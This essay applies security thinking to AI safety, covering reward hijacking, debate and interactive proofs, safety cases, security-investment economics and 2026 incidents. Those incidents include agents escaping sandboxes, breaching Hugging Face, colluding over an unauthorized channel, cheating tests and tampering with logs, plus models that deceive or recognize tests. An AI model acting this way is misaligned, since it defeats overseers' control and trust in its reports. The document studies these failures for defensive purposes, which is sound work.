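The isolation that SL5 requires would keep thieves away from a model's weights. Some AI safety researchers want developers to plan for another possible attacker, the model itself. They expect a system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal to find some that its designers overlooked, whether or not it is malicious. They conclude that designers should distrust their own work as much as cipher designers do.

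### What a strong search finds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this argument in a series of articles between 2015 and 2017. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, he considers a program that reads one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, it would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, so the flaw would never show up by accident. But someone who understands the program may be able to construct such an input directly.

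Yudkowsky thought an attacker's search for a particular outcome mattered more here than its hostility. Any process that selects strongly for one kind of outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined, and a capable AI pursuing a goal is such a process.

His main example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general-purpose agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI chooses the actions that will bring it the most reward, and Hutter imagined that its makers would control the reward and give it for good behaviour. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent could get even more reward by seizing control of the reward signal. The agent would still be working as specified, because it is designed only to maximize reward.

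The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress its sensory data would take up science and art. Yudkowsky answered that it could earn far more reward by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted strings look random, so the AI can't compress them at first, but with the key it can compress them to almost nothing.

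Yudkowsky thought that people who propose such goals stop searching once they find the behaviour they hoped for. Schneier's law describes the same mistake among cipher designers. Yudkowsky therefore wanted AI designers to treat every proposal as flawed until other people had tried hard to break it, and to state proposals precisely enough that nobody could deny a flaw once someone found it.

Both examples describe idealized systems that find the best possible way to reach their goal. They show that the best way to reach a goal can be terrible, but they are much weaker evidence that a model trained by today's methods would pursue its goal that single-mindedly.

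### Harmless failures and ordinary paranoia

This way of thinking is called the security mindset, a term from computer security. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes it as the habit of looking at any product or rule and asking how to get around it. One of its examples is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could mail ants, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote down.

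In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a 2008 post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, the computer scientist Edward Felten asked why a security expert would care about misdirected ants, which do little damage. He answered that an attacker can often combine several harmless failures into a harmful one. In his example, companies that didn't want replies to their e-mails sent them from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, presumably thinking that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

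A careful engineer could have avoided this by working out what might arrive at the address. Felten preferred to fix the oddity without that analysis, because relying on the analysis "protects you if you're clever", while fixing the oddity always protects you. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD similarly treat any bug that might crash the system as a security flaw, even if nobody can see how to exploit it, because a crash means they were wrong about how their code behaves.

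Yudkowsky took Felten's advice further by separating the security mindset from what he called ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. If that seems too weak, they encrypt that key with a second hidden key, and so on up to seven. But an intruder who can read the whole disk gets all seven keys at once, so the extra ones add very little.

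Someone with the security mindset is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the disk, so they make the design safer by removing that assumption. They store only a hash of each password, which the computer can use to check what a user types but can't turn back into the password. An intruder who reads the file can't log in with its contents alone, though they can still guess weak passwords and check them against the hashes.

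### An AI that doesn't look for a way out

Applying this approach to AI, Yudkowsky wanted the main protection to be a system that doesn't want to hurt people or defeat its safeguards, with locks and monitors as a backup in case that fails. His test was to ask what the system would do if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would do something terrible, the only protection is that it isn't yet capable enough, and its designers are running a search that will hurt them if it succeeds.

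In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls proposing to measure how fast an AI improves itself while it runs overnight. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. The system could stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval, which would be safe at any speed as long as the mechanism worked. For the same reason, he preferred a list of permitted methods to a list of forbidden ones, because the system would then need a person's approval before acting, even if everyone was asleep.

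He also doubted that people could contain a system much more intelligent than themselves, whatever barriers they built, because it would find a route they hadn't thought of or persuade somebody to help. On this view, safety depends almost entirely on the system's aims. Yet nobody knows how to give a trained model a chosen set of aims or check that it has them, and nobody can test it by actually giving it unlimited power. A password hash is a finished technique that any programmer can use, whereas Yudkowsky's principle only describes what a corresponding technique for AI would have to achieve.

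### Christiano's search for failures

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who had led research on AI alignment at OpenAI, described how he looked for a training method that would rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a given method leads to this depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, so he looked for one that would work however those facts turned out.

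His procedure alternates between two steps. He proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI. If he finds one, he changes the method or looks for a new one. In terms of the minimax formula, *A* becomes the set of plausible ways training could turn out, and a single member that leads to disaster is enough to reject a design. He gave three examples:

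1. An AI predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plans they like. In the failure story, it understands the world better than its raters and finds a plan for gaining control of the cameras. It then shows people a pleasant fiction.
2. AI assistants help the raters by pointing out consequences they missed. This fails if the AI's picture of events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, came from a training process too complex for any assistant to retrace.
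3. Training searches only for models of the world that people can understand with help. Christiano imagined an AI that learns to predict everything from the movement of atoms. People could follow the rules for atoms and predict the next video frame without learning whether anyone had tampered with the camera.

He then noticed that the last story contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate in atomic detail a world that includes the computer itself. Stories that contradict themselves don't count, so this one didn't defeat the method, but he thought a less extreme version would.

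This work is fast because thinking of one failure is usually easier than predicting how an algorithm will behave in practice. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story, though he didn't expect a proof of safety. He thought it about as likely that theory would yield no big insights and only experiments would matter.

The weak point is the reliance on judging what is "plausible". Researchers can test an attack on a cipher by checking whether it recovers the message, but they can't run a story to find out whether it could happen, so they may disagree about it. Christiano acknowledged this and compared it to the early days of modern cryptography, when people told informal stories about how an attacker might learn a secret. Those stories eventually became formal definitions such as semantic security. He hoped for something similar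 in alignment, but one precedent from a field with much more precise questions only modestly supports that hope.

### Binding a prover you can't trust

Christiano's first two failures both happen because the AI knows more than the people checking it. Computer scientists have studied an exact version of this problem since 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie tries to convince a checker that has little computing power.

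Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published the standard example in 1986. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling. To show that they differ, it would seemingly have to check that every relabelling fails, and a graph with 100 points has about 10¹⁵⁸ of them.

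Take two graphs with six points each. In one, the lines form a hexagon. In the other, they form two separate triangles. Both have six lines, with two meeting at every point. In each round:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs.
2. The checker shuffles the labels on its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph the checker started with.

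If the graphs differ, the prover can always answer correctly. In this example, it only has to follow the lines and see whether they pass through all six points before returning to the start. Telling large graphs apart may be very hard, but the prover has unlimited computing power.

Now suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are hexagons with their points numbered in different orders. Six labels can go round a hexagon in 60 distinct ways, and after shuffling, each way is equally likely whichever graph the checker chose. The prover's message contains no information about the coin, so no amount of computing helps, and the prover is right half the time. The chance that it survives *k* rounds is

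(1/2)ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ

Each extra round halves a lying prover's chance of passing every round, so after 20 rounds the chance is less than one in a million. The checker only has to toss a coin and shuffle some labels. This resembles the indistinguishability game for encryption, except that here the prover supports its claim by guessing the coin toss correctly.

Around 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund and three colleagues, Adi Shamir proved that such methods let a weak checker verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. One example is working out who wins certain board games with perfect play.

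These guarantees depend on what the prover can access as well as on the mathematics. In the graph protocol, the result of the checker's coin flip has to stay secret, because a prover that could read the checker's memory would answer correctly every time. A prover that could edit the checker's records could pass without answering.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a similar way to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one successfully, making honesty the winning strategy.

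Suppose one debater claims that the 1,048,576 entries in a company's accounts add up to $5 million, and the judge has time to look at only one entry. The debater has to give a total for each half of the accounts. The opponent picks the half it thinks is wrong, the first debater splits that half the same way, and they continue until one entry is left, which the judge looks up. The judge can see whether each pair of totals adds up to the figure it came from. If they add up and the original total was false, at least one half must have a false total too, so an honest opponent can follow the error down to a false entry in 20 steps. If the original total was true, the first debater can give true figures throughout, and the opponent will find no error.

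Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who hears only one side can settle what is believed to be a much smaller class of questions. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

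The accounts are an easy case, because the honest debater knows every subtotal. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported a problem from their experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake so hard to find that neither side knows where it is. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but can't point to a faulty step, so the judge sees only a series of reasonable claims.

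Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras reduced the work required of the honest debater in two later papers. In the 2018 proof, the honest debater could need an astronomical amount of computation. In the versions of debate in the 2023 paper, it needs only a manageable amount, even against a dishonest opponent that uses far more. These versions require the debaters to break a question into steps that a person can judge.

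The 2025 paper dealt with mistakes that nobody can locate. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each of them a probability. The prover may then challenge any probability as too high or too low. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. The estimator can give every step 99.9%, and the prover can't show that any of these figures is far off. But the chance that all the steps are correct is

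0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so the argument fails to convince, though nobody has found the mistake. An estimator could also take a little off every step of a sound argument. The guarantee that a true claim will win therefore covers only questions with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly moves when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Nobody knows how many of the questions people would want to ask a powerful AI have such arguments.

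Several assumptions behind these proofs are much less safe with people and trained models than with graphs. Repeating the graph check makes errors rarer because the checker makes a new random choice in every round. But a human judge has consistent blind spots, and repeating a debate 20 times doesn't help if the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim every time. The proofs also assume that the debaters are real opponents, but two copies of one model might do better by cooperating. Training might not find the honest strategy even where one exists. Finally, the proofs assume that the debaters can only argue and cannot interfere with the judge or the scoring.

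Experiments with real judges have had encouraging but limited results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters knew more than the judges but weren't far more intelligent, so the experiment didn't test the case the theory was meant for.

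### Whether security is the right comparison

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejected the comparison with security in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that security experts need their unusual habits because they face intelligent enemies whom they didn't create and can't change. A developer has no enemy at the start, and the model's aims come out of training, so treating training as a contest assumes the failure it is supposed to prevent. Later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose listed advantages that developers have over anyone guarding a human prisoner. Developers can read and change every number in the model and rerun the same situation thousands of times, and training directly adjusts whatever inside the model produced a bad answer.

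Alex Turner made a related argument in 2022 that an AI built to get high ratings from a separate judge has a reason to look for plans that fool the judge. An AI that itself cares about, say, its users' health has no such reason, because a plan that only appeared to improve their health would not achieve its goal. Turner concluded that many of the failures researchers worried about came from designs in which an AI searches hard for plans that an imperfect judge will rate highly, and that designers should avoid such designs.

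This is close to Yudkowsky's rule against running a search that will hurt you if it succeeds. Both sides want an AI that isn't looking for a way around its overseers, but they disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce one and how much goes wrong if training doesn't quite succeed.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it doesn't depend on hostility. A training program that rewards a model for passing tests also rewards any way of passing them that the testers failed to rule out, and it searches for such ways across millions of attempts. Being able to read every weight also helps less than it sounds, because researchers still can't explain what most of the weights do together. Repeated testing helps only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left the company in 2026, warned that the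 latest models may recognize an alignment test and behave well while it lasts, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Pope's objection is strongest against confident predictions of disaster. Cryptographers' pessimism is justified because they have seen thousands of real ciphers fail, but a thought experiment about a future AI provides no comparable record. The objection is a weaker reason to drop precautions, because a developer who doesn't know what aims training has produced can't rule out that the system is an adversary. By 2026 developers also had some real cases to examine.

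### Tests that reached real systems

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for very long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures, and the company paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. It noted that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

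A more serious case was already under way. In July OpenAI was internally testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other outside services, including a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs.

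About 1,200 AI agents ran in separate sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. The containment was designed on the assumption that each agent would work alone, but the agents shared a channel that nobody had authorized. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what Greenblatt and two other investigators found there. Within four hours, the agents had developed a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. Interactive proofs and debate both assume that the party being checked can't tamper with the checker's records.

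OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. The incident looks like the sort of harmless failure that Felten wanted people to fix on principle. Still, the decision is easier to criticize in hindsight, and outsiders don't know how many similar alerts came to nothing.

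They may not find out, because OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the June alert. The full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

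Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during tests of hacking ability. Anadolu Agency's report describes the tests as misconfigured, which suggests that the testers were relying on the tests being isolated from real systems when they weren't. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* includes a headline about whether Anthropic's account was a real worry or marketing. A company that sells capable models gains something from their reputation for power, but admitting to a break-in also carries legal and commercial risks.

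These cases don't settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Pope. The models were doing hacking tests, and OpenAI's had reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of an ordinary assistant's goals. OpenAI's agents seem to have been pursuing a high score, and the published findings show no sign that they wanted to harm anyone. But that fits Yudkowsky's claim that a strong search is enough to cause trouble. It also counts against any containment plan that assumes the system inside won't look for a way out.

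OpenAI says it responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and putting its largest planned training run on hold. In September an agent in training used a gap in the new internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission.

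### Safety cases

On 29 September OpenAI proposed that developers work towards writing a safety case before training a leading model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The developer has to show why the system is safe.

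In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky had similarly advised individual designers to write down the story of why a system is secure, check that it includes every factual assumption, and ask whether they believe each one. He warned against entries such as "the login system works", which state a hope as a fact. "The sandbox will contain the model" has the same fault, whereas somebody can check that no cable connects the machine to the internet.

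The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. Each measure supports an assumption that a safety case would need.

| Assumption | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward cheating | Review the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalize attempts to exploit the test environment |
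| The model's written reasoning reveals its plans | Keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it |
| The model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere | Track whether it recognizes tests, and stop if this passes a set threshold |
| The sandbox has no gaps | Have partly trained models attack it, and repair what they find |
| Someone will notice trouble in time | Monitor agents live, alert a person on duty and automatically pause the run |
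| The records are accurate | Store transcripts where nobody can alter them |

The proposal also calls for written dissents before training begins and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour.

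Zvi thought the plan far better than existing practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He was uneasy about its reliance on lists, since a list of risks contains only the ones somebody thought of. The same worry applies to ordinary paranoia. He also wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. This follows Felten's rule, because a blocked attempt disproves the assumption that the model isn't trying to escape, even though it does no damage.

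By November OpenAI had started to use safety cases and had changed some of the assumptions behind its training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and that the responsible course for now is to train leading models without live internet access. The company has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the system or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This lets it test containment against inventive attackers before a real failure occurs. However, a model that deliberately held back in these tests would make the containment look stronger than it is.

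OpenAI combines containment with alignment training and monitoring, and relies most on containment early in training, when it knows least about a model's aims. Yudkowsky had argued for one main defence that should be enough on its own. OpenAI does not yet have such a defence, so it has to hope that its layers fail independently.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and the limits would rise as safeguards improve. OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Interactive proofs let a limited checker verify answers from a prover with unlimited computing power,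 but only for exactly defined questions. For other questions, the proposal would limit how far the AI, as prover, could surpass the humans checking it.

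## Choosing how strong an attacker to assume

A designer can always imagine a stronger attacker, but preparing for one takes money, time and users' patience. Some security researchers think their field prepares for the wrong attackers, or has no way of telling when it has prepared enough.

### Schneier against nightmare scenarios

Bruce Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) criticizes imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. It is mainly about counterterrorism policy, such as airport searches.

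Schneier objects that in worst-case thinking, people consider what could go wrong with an action and ignore its benefits. They also expect anyone who supports the action to prove that a disaster is impossible, which can't be done. The same reasoning can justify opposite decisions, since a nuclear plant might melt down, but a country without one might run out of power and fall into anarchy. It also rewards ignorance, because people who know little about a danger can imagine anything.

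These objections are strongest against a designer who puts every imaginable attack into *A*, the set of attacks in the minimax formula. A threat model limits *A*, and the designer can also add the cost *C*(*d*) of each design:

min over *d* ∈ *D* of [ *C*(*d*) + max over *a* ∈ *A* of *L*(*d*, *a*) ]

This version compares the worst outcome of building the plant with the worst outcome of not building it, so it no longer supports opposite decisions. Somebody still has to estimate how bad each outcome would be. That is fairly easy for a cipher, since the worst outcome is that the attacker reads or forges messages. The worst outcome of releasing an AI model is much harder to identify, so Schneier's warning about imagination applies more strongly there.

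Schneier wants people to estimate probabilities instead. A reader commented on the essay that nobody has reliable probabilities for nearly unique events and that invented ones can be worse than admitting ignorance, citing the mathematics banks used to price mortgage investments before the financial crisis. Probabilities are even less reliable when attackers respond to them. If everyone stops locking their windows because burglars rarely enter through them, burglars will start using windows.

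In an essay on his blog's page *Entries Tagged "threat models"*, Schneier recommends threat models as a way to weigh risks, defences and the costs of both.

### Measures that only accumulate

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made a more technical criticism in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), concluding that nobody can refute a claim that some security measure is necessary. Refuting it would require proof that a system is secure without the measure, and observation can only show that a system is insecure, as when an attack succeeds.

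To disprove an expert's claim that a secure password needs at least eight characters, someone would have to find a shorter password that is secure, but nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but somebody might guess it next year. New attacks can therefore lengthen the list of security measures, but a lack of incidents can't show that a measure on it is unnecessary.

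The result can be a list of advice that nobody could follow. A person who uses a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts must remember 4,525 random bits, 4,000 for the passwords and about 525 for matching them to the accounts. This is like memorizing pi to 1,362 places. Choosing which advice to ignore is also difficult, because the 231 experts in a survey Herley cites disagreed widely about what mattered most.

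Threat models have the same problem. A successful attack will reveal that a designer was wrong to assume attackers couldn't do something, but no observation will reveal that the designer was wrong to assume they could.

Herley himself provides much of the best reply. People can still test the claim that a measure is *sufficient*, because one successful attack refutes it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. But counterexamples give no reason to drop a measure. To decide whether to drop one, Herley suggests stating the conditions under which it should make a difference. For example, lifeboats help passengers only when a ship sinks, so a fair test of them looks only at ships that sank.

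Security testers can measure whether a defense helps by attacking a system with and without it. Sharma and colleagues ran machine-written jailbreaks against Anthropic's model in this way and found that its filters reduced the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. If the rate hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had some reason to remove the filters. Even then, a defender of the filters could have said that they would stop a "sufficiently motivated attacker", a phrase Herley criticizes as too vague to test.

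Evidence of a security measure's drawbacks can also justify removing it. In 2017 NIST advised organizations to stop making people change their passwords regularly, partly because people who expect to change a password tend to choose a weaker one. Herley thinks waste matters most when it recurs. An unnecessarily complicated key exchange costs money mostly once, during design, whereas a password rule takes up users' time for as long as it is in force. Wrongful refusals by an AI filter are also a recurring burden.

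### The Mossad or somebody else

In his humorous column *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014) divided all attackers into the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. He argued that a good password and common sense will stop everyone else, while nothing will stop the Mossad. His serious complaint was that researchers studied exotic attacks on pacemakers while ordinary people still had no easy way to create strong passwords they could remember. The bank and meter frauds that Anderson and Needham described support him, since most of those attackers exploited simple blunders.

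But many attackers fall between the two groups. RAND's five classes include criminal gangs and ordinary intelligence agencies, and a defence can stop a gang even if the most capable states could get past it. Even those states can run only a handful of their largest operations each year, so a defence that forces them to use one would protect most targets.

Most designers of anonymous communication systems assume an attacker who can watch or interfere with the whole network. Gallagher, Barradas and Santos (2023) argue that this assumption may hide useful compromises between security and convenience that would work against more limited attackers. Their argument counts against Mickens's division of attackers into two groups, but it supports his complaint about designing only for the strongest opponent.

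### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists choose a level of protection by comparing its cost with the loss it prevents. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. In their model, *t* is the probability of an attack, λ is the loss if it succeeds, and *L* = *t*λ. The vulnerability *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. Spending *z* dollars lowers that probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each further dollar helps less than the one before. The company should choose the *z* that maximizes

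[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of being attacked, would lose $1 million, and would fail to stop half of all attacks. *L* is then $400,000, and the expected loss is $200,000. Suppose also that

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* ÷ (1 + *z*/100,000)

so that spending $100,000 halves the chance of a successful attack. The best amount to spend is $41,421, or 21% of the expected loss. An attack would still succeed 35% of the time. Spending the full $100,000 would lower this to 25%, but the extra $58,579 would reduce the expected loss by only $41,421. A cipher designer would consider a 35% success rate a complete failure, while this company is right to accept it.

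Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for *S*. The example belongs to one of them. In the other, *S* = *v*^(α*z*+1), where α measures how much each dollar helps. The best spending *z*\*, as a share of the expected loss, is then

*z*\* ÷ *vL* = ln(*x*) ÷ *x*, where *x* = −α*vL* ln(*v*)

if *x* is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. The largest value ln(*x*) ÷ *x* can take is 1/*e*, or about 37%, when *x* = *e* ≈ 2.72. The family in the example never exceeds 37% either.

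Under the second formula, it can also make sense to leave very exposed information unprotected. If *L* is $400,000 and α is 0.00001, the company should spend nothing when *v* is above about 0.7, because protection would cost more than it was worth. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a planned sale of part of a business. So many people may know about the sale that trying to keep it secret is hopeless.

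The 37% limit isn't a general law. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found functions that meet all the model's conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to almost 100%. For example, if each dollar spent removes slightly more than a dollar of expected loss, it is worth spending $190,000 to completely remove a $200,000 expected loss. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions describes real security spending.

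### Losses the model can't handle

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets from their model. The company in the model treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million, which is unreasonable if losing $1 billion would destroy it. If nobody can set an upper limit on the loss, capping spending at 37% of the expected loss doesn't limit spending either.

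A company also has little financial reason to count losses that fall on other people. Suppose misuse of a model has an expected cost of $200,000 to its developer and $10 million to everyone else. Under the 37% rule, the developer would spend at most about $74,000. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) calculated that counting outsiders' losses raises the best spending for society by at most 37% of those losses, or $3.7 million here. The developer still has no reason to pay for that increase. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) gives the same explanation for why companies may rationally spend too little.

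Finally, the model requires probabilities, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find them. Suppose an attack would cost $100 billion, and estimates of its annual probability range from one in a million to one in 100. The 37% limit could then be from $37,000 to $370 million a year. The model also treats the probability of an attack as fixed, although attackers often seek out weak targets.

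A designer can still use the worst-case rule in these cases because it needs no probabilities. But the rule can require a lot of spending, and the amount depends on how much it costs the defender to make an attack harder.

### What each side pays

Each extra key bit adds almost no work for the user and doubles the work of a brute-force search. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key increases the user's work by 40%, from 10 rounds of encryption to 14, but multiplies the work of trying every key by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Because encryption favours the defender so heavily, designers have little reason to argue over exactly how powerful the attacker might be.

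Nobody has found an AI safeguard with a similar ratio.

| Protection | Added cost to the defender | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One more key bit | Almost nothing | Twice as much searching |
| Anthropic's filters of early 2025 | About 24% more computing, plus some wrongful refusals | At most 336 hours of work for the winning team of two |
| Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data | Less than 1% more computing during training | More than about $100 of computing, plus the cost of finding suitable text |
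| CaMeL, which separates commands from data | Nearly three times as much text, and fewer tasks completed | Unknown, as almost no attacks in the tests succeeded |

The AI figures come from particular tests, and they don't show how much effort an attack would take if the developer spent twice as much on defenses. The time British testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about fortyfold between two systems, but no developer knows how to reliably produce another increase of that size.

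Isolating a model can cost the defender more than an attack costs the attacker. RAND asks for twice as many independent layers at SL4 as at SL3, and twice as many again at SL5, and each level makes the model harder to work with. RAND assumes its strongest attackers can spend up to $1 billion per operation, while the secure data centres Nevo wants the US government to build would cost tens of billions. This comparison overstates the gap, because the data centres would also do useful work and the attacker's budget leaves out spies and equipment the state already has. Still, a developer has to be much more selective about when to assume an SL5 attacker than about when to use a 256-bit key.

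### When skill becomes cheap

Mickens's advice assumes that most attackers have little skill, and AI is making that assumption less safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

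By May, Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a test network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it had failed to do in April. Both networks contained deliberate weaknesses and had no defenders.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single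 run.)

RAND's weakest attacker, a hobbyist with $1,000 and several days, could afford five such runs. That doesn't give the hobbyist a state's abilities. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alerts, a Windows password protection was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a shortcut. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test didn't show a model could evade a capable security team, but he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

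The hobbyist would also need a model without working safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

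If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, anyone could download a comparable model between January and April 2027. Those dates may be too early. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the large advances of spring 2026. In a later test described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the new open-weight leader was still far behind the best American models.

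Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release didn't cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about later models or more determined attackers. As Herley argued, a period without a successful attack doesn't show that a system is secure.

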